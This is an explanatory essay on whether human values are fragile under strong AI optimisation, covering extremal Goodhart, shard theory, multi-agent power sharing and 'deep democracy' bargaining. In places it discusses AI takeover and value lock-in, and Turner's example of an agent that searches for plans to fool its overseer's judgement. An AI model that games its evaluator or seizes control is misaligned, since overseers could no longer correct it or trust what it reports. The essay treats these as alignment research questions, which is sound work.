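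People often draw a broader lesson, that strongly optimising for slightly wrong values leads somewhere worthless. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if we began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The error in this example is in how a component is defined, not in its weight, so giving the distorted idea of happiness more weight wouldn't help and might do harm.

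How much is lost depends on what counts as a slight difference. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that adding a minus sign to a description of our values barely changes the text but produces the worst possible result. But as a change in weights, going from +0.5 to −0.5 is enormous. It also notes that small changes usually have small effects, for instance when a smooth, bowl-shaped function represents the values. It holds that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations an AI might plausibly end up with would lead to catastrophe, and a non-trivial fraction to a good outcome.

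### How optimisation finds the errors

If an agent's score for every available option is within ε of that option's true value, the agent loses at most 2ε by choosing the option with the highest score. This is because it may overrate the option it picks by ε and underrate the best one by ε. For example, if the right weights are 51/49 but the agent uses 49/51, and payoffs range from 0 to 1, every score is off by at most 0.02, so the agent loses at most 0.04.

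A catastrophe therefore requires an available option with a badly wrong score. The usual argument that such options will exist is *extremal Goodhart*, a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. As Carlsmith explains it, two sets of values may agree well over a limited range of familiar options but no longer agree over the much larger range that extreme optimisation searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong values may then be no better than a random one on the right values.

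Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories similarly agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, but they recommend completely different things in extreme cases.

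Whether optimising for a score still increases true value depends on the errors in the score. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. An option that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. Optimising harder therefore still increases the expected true value, but by only half as much as the score.

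The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, because a very high score is then nearly always a mistake. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent. It calls the case "weak" when the expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" when it falls to its minimum.

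If the true value is a weighted sum of components with limited ranges, a small change in the weights changes every score only slightly, so it can't cause a collapse like this. The broad claim about slightly different values therefore needs a further assumption, such as a component whose payoffs have no upper limit, a component that is defined incorrectly, or goods that can't make up for one another. Carlsmith likewise says that the extremal Goodhart argument isn't airtight, and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

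Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends think that endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss in a simulation, would be fine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures are close to worthless. Classical utilitarians might disagree about the exact form of the best possible pleasure, and so place very little value on each other's ideal futures. Someone who took the argument far enough couldn't even trust their own future self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks that many people would create futures far better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

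One could avoid this problem by assuming that people's values would converge if they thought long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A less demanding reply is that differences between people are often about how much weight to give each value, which the loss bound covers. This reply doesn't help with disagreements about what happiness is.

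### Doubts about the examples

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has argued that the usual examples prove too little because they all involve someone trying to write down human values and leaving something out entirely. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A modern machine-learning system also models faces imperfectly, but the faces it produces usually look like faces. Values that an AI learned from examples might similarly be slightly wrong without lacking anything essential.

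The comparison works for typical outputs but less well for extreme ones. In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that searching for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network often produces noise and strange patterns. An AI that imitated good human decisions would resemble the system producing typical faces, while one that searched for the highest-scoring future would be closer to the search for the most activating image. Grace's analogy therefore holds only if there is a limit on how hard the AI optimises, or if its learned idea of value remains accurate in extreme cases.

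Grace also doubts the fragility argument because it seems to assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually, people can keep changing it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. Grace regards this as an empirical question that has received little analysis. Even if some error became permanent, the resulting world might still be wonderful, though not the best possible.

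In the same discussion, John Wentworth, another researcher, objected that nobody has specified the right measure of distance between sets of values. Two ideas that seem close to a person may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, and vice versa. Wentworth then suggested looking at how steeply value falls as the world moves away from its best state in different directions. If we approximate value near the best state with a quadratic, a move of size d lowers value by ½kd², where k is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 lowers value by 0.005 when k is 1 and by 0.5 when k is 100. Value can therefore be robust to some errors and fragile to others of the same size, depending on which directions the available options allow.

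In the other model, Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind shard theory, considered an agent that knows nothing about which goal is right. Turner reported a proof that no policy can guarantee such an agent more than half of what it could have achieved had it known. For example, if the frontier is straight and the agent can't tell whether A or B is right, an even split guarantees half, while any other split could leave it with less. Turner took this to support the modest part of Yudkowsky's claim, that something has to steer the future towards what people value. The proof doesn't show how precise the steering must be, which Turner argued depends on the situation as well as on the values.

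### Values that steer decisions

Turner has also argued that an agent's values don't have to be exact. In shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions, not a formula the agent tries to maximise. Turner imagines two students, one slightly more motivated by grades and the other by learning. The first practises test-taking tricks, and the second sometimes forgets a quiz while reading about physics. Both probably learn a lot and get good marks. Similarly, a person who likes sweets has thousands of small dispositions towards them, such as salivating when someone mentions sweets before dinner. Removing one disposition wouldn't stop them from liking sweets.

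Turner imagines two children whose mother wants them to work hard. The first cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If clever enough, this child will look for plans that fool her, so her judgement has to be right about every plan the child could think of. The second cares about working hard, so it has no reason to look for plans that only seem like hard work and some reason to avoid them, though errors still occur.

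If this is right, extremal Goodhart is much less of a problem, because the agent doesn't select the option its values are most mistaken about. But the argument holds only if the agent keeps making decisions this way as it becomes more capable. In Turner's rough sketch, an agent that wants to produce diamonds considers a few changes to its plan at a time and accepts a change if it predicts more diamonds as a result. This is still optimisation, but the agent searches far fewer options than it would if it picked the best of all possible plans. A more powerful agent would presumably search more widely, and avoiding extremal Goodhart would then depend on its recognising when its own predictions were unreliable.

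Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised two further problems in a discussion with Turner and others. One is that an AI with many values might care about people but give them only a small share of the universe. Dai thinks this could be an existential catastrophe, because the future would be worth far less than it could have been.

The loss depends on how value grows with resources. If value is proportional to resources, a 1% share of the universe is worth 1% of the whole. If value grows with the square root of resources, the share is worth 10%, and if it grows with the tenth root, about 63%. Dai's worry is therefore strongest if returns don't diminish much even on the scale of galaxies. The loss also depends on how the AI combines its values. With constant returns and no good compromise, a component with 1% of the weight gets 1% of the resources under the weighted Nash solution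 and nothing under a weighted sum.

The other problem Dai raises is that the component that cares about people might itself be distorted. It might have to care about them in exactly the right way to avoid various dystopias, and if several components cared about people, each might have to do so in exactly the right way. A larger share of resources wouldn't fix a distortion. If a component valued the feeling of friendship but not actual friends, giving it the whole universe would fill the universe with people who wrongly believed they had friends.

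In reply, Turner rejects the claim that an AI's values must pick out the right plan even when the AI searches for plans that exploit flaws in those values. But Turner finds it plausible that the outcome is sensitive to how the caring components influence decisions. In that case, an AI might have to learn many "niceness parameters" to treat people well, which could be very hard. This is a substantial concession, although it makes the difficulty a matter of training rather than of finding a perfect formula. Turner still thinks it is much easier to get part of an AI's motivation right than all of it, and that having more interests taking part in the bargaining makes it more likely that some of them are good.

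An agent with many competing drives may eventually settle on a stable way of resolving conflicts between them. Dai also asked how it would do that, and what would correct a distorted drive before it became permanent. Shard theory doesn't yet have a detailed answer. An agent that settled on a weighted sum could end up ignoring drives that had previously influenced its everyday decisions.

### Would many agents help?

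In a later essay, Carlsmith considers whether value is less fragile when many agents with different values share power, as some people expect, even if none of the agents has exactly your values. In the simplest model, it seems not to be. If the agents divide the universe and each optimises its own part, you might get a universe of paperclips, staples and drawing pins instead of one of paperclips alone.

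Carlsmith looks for a better explanation but doesn't find a convincing one. Agents that limit each other's power might optimise less intensely, or their interaction might produce something healthier than a set of separate domains. Carlsmith thinks the second possibility deserves more work, but nobody has explained why the result would be good by the standards of someone who isn't represented.

If one of the agents shares your values, you get at least something from its part of the universe. If each agent has only some of your values, dividing the universe among them helps when what matters is the total amount of each good. For example, an equal split between x₁ and x₂ maximizes √(x₁·x₂). But in Yudkowsky's examples, the goods have to occur together. If half the universe contained conscious minds repeating a single experience and the other half contained unconscious explorers, there would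 be plenty of consciousness and novelty, but no conscious being would experience anything new. Giving each agent a share therefore doesn't preserve goods that have to occur together, unless the agents trade or cooperate to combine them.

If value is fragile between different agents, each agent also has a strong reason to keep the others from taking control, because the winner's future may be nearly worthless to everyone else. People with different values then have a reason to race to build powerful AI first, or to agree on a compromise in advance.

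### Deep democracy

John's 2025 proposal, *deep democracy*, is a compromise of this kind. It would aim advanced AI at a process that is sensitive to every person's whole set of values, including how strongly they hold them. Unlike majority rule, it would keep some place in the future for even very unusual values. John also argues that nobody would have to race to build the AI first, because the outcome would be the same whoever did.

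The post doesn't specify a mechanism, which could be voting, bargaining between AIs that represent different people, or markets with roughly equal wealth. In the comments, John favours Nash bargaining. Elsewhere, writing as tylermjohn, he calls for a technical "bargain solver" that would let AI systems find the best compromise for a group.

John's case is strongest for people who think the best futures are vastly better than the default. Suppose someone thinks that matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is 10²⁰ times as valuable as ordinary matter. If nobody arranges any matter that way, almost all the possible value is lost. If this person controls a thousandth of the universe's resources, they get about a thousandth of the highest possible value, which is still enormously better than the default.

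A commenter asked why such a person wouldn't prefer a small chance of controlling everything. If value grows in proportion to resources, a one in a thousand chance of everything is worth the same as a guaranteed thousandth. John accepts that someone with a lot of power might find the gamble worthwhile, but replies that races waste resources and that others may punish anyone who tries to take over. So for people who don't mind risk, the case for deep democracy rests on avoiding conflict and gaining from trade. People whose values show diminishing returns have an additional reason to prefer the guaranteed share.

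Another objection is that the Nash solution can produce a tiny fraction of the highest possible total value. Suppose a thousand people divide a budget, and each values it in proportion to the share they receive. One of them would get 1,000,000 units of value from the whole budget, and each of the others would get 1. With equal weights and a fallback of zero, the Nash solution gives everyone a thousandth of the budget. The total is about 1,001 units, or 0.1% of the maximum. John answers that Nash bargaining isn't meant to maximise the total, and that its advantage is that it doesn't require comparing one person's units of value with another's. Whether the low total counts as a loss therefore depends on whether one thinks such comparisons are meaningful.

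A third commenter imagined that 1% of people care about wild animal suffering, 49% want to spread nature, and the rest care about neither. John expects directly opposed values to cancel out, so the minority might reduce the spread of nature only slightly. But the two groups could also agree to spread nature in a form that involves less suffering. As with any Nash bargain, the result would depend on what happens if they fail to agree.

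Deep democracy can also leave components out. If only humans take part, animals have no weight of their own, but if every creature with feelings takes part, insects might outweigh everyone else. John acknowledges that deciding who belongs is a value judgement and suggests starting with human voters, who can use their influence to give animals a larger role. Animals would then have some indirect weight as long as enough voters cared about them, which is much better than none if their welfare is essential to a good future.

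Some critics prefer less central planning. One commenter argued that trade already does much of what John wants, and that redistributing wealth might help people without resources more than a new political procedure would. John largely agreed, and counts a highly redistributive market economy as one version of deep democracy. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a related case against other proposals for governing the far future, which it says sound liberal but risk becoming illiberal in practice. It recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead of creating radically new ones. The same warning would apply to deep democracy if one central system had to measure everyone's values and carry out the bargain. Any error in its measurements would affect the whole future, whereas people who controlled their own shares could notice and correct mistakes.
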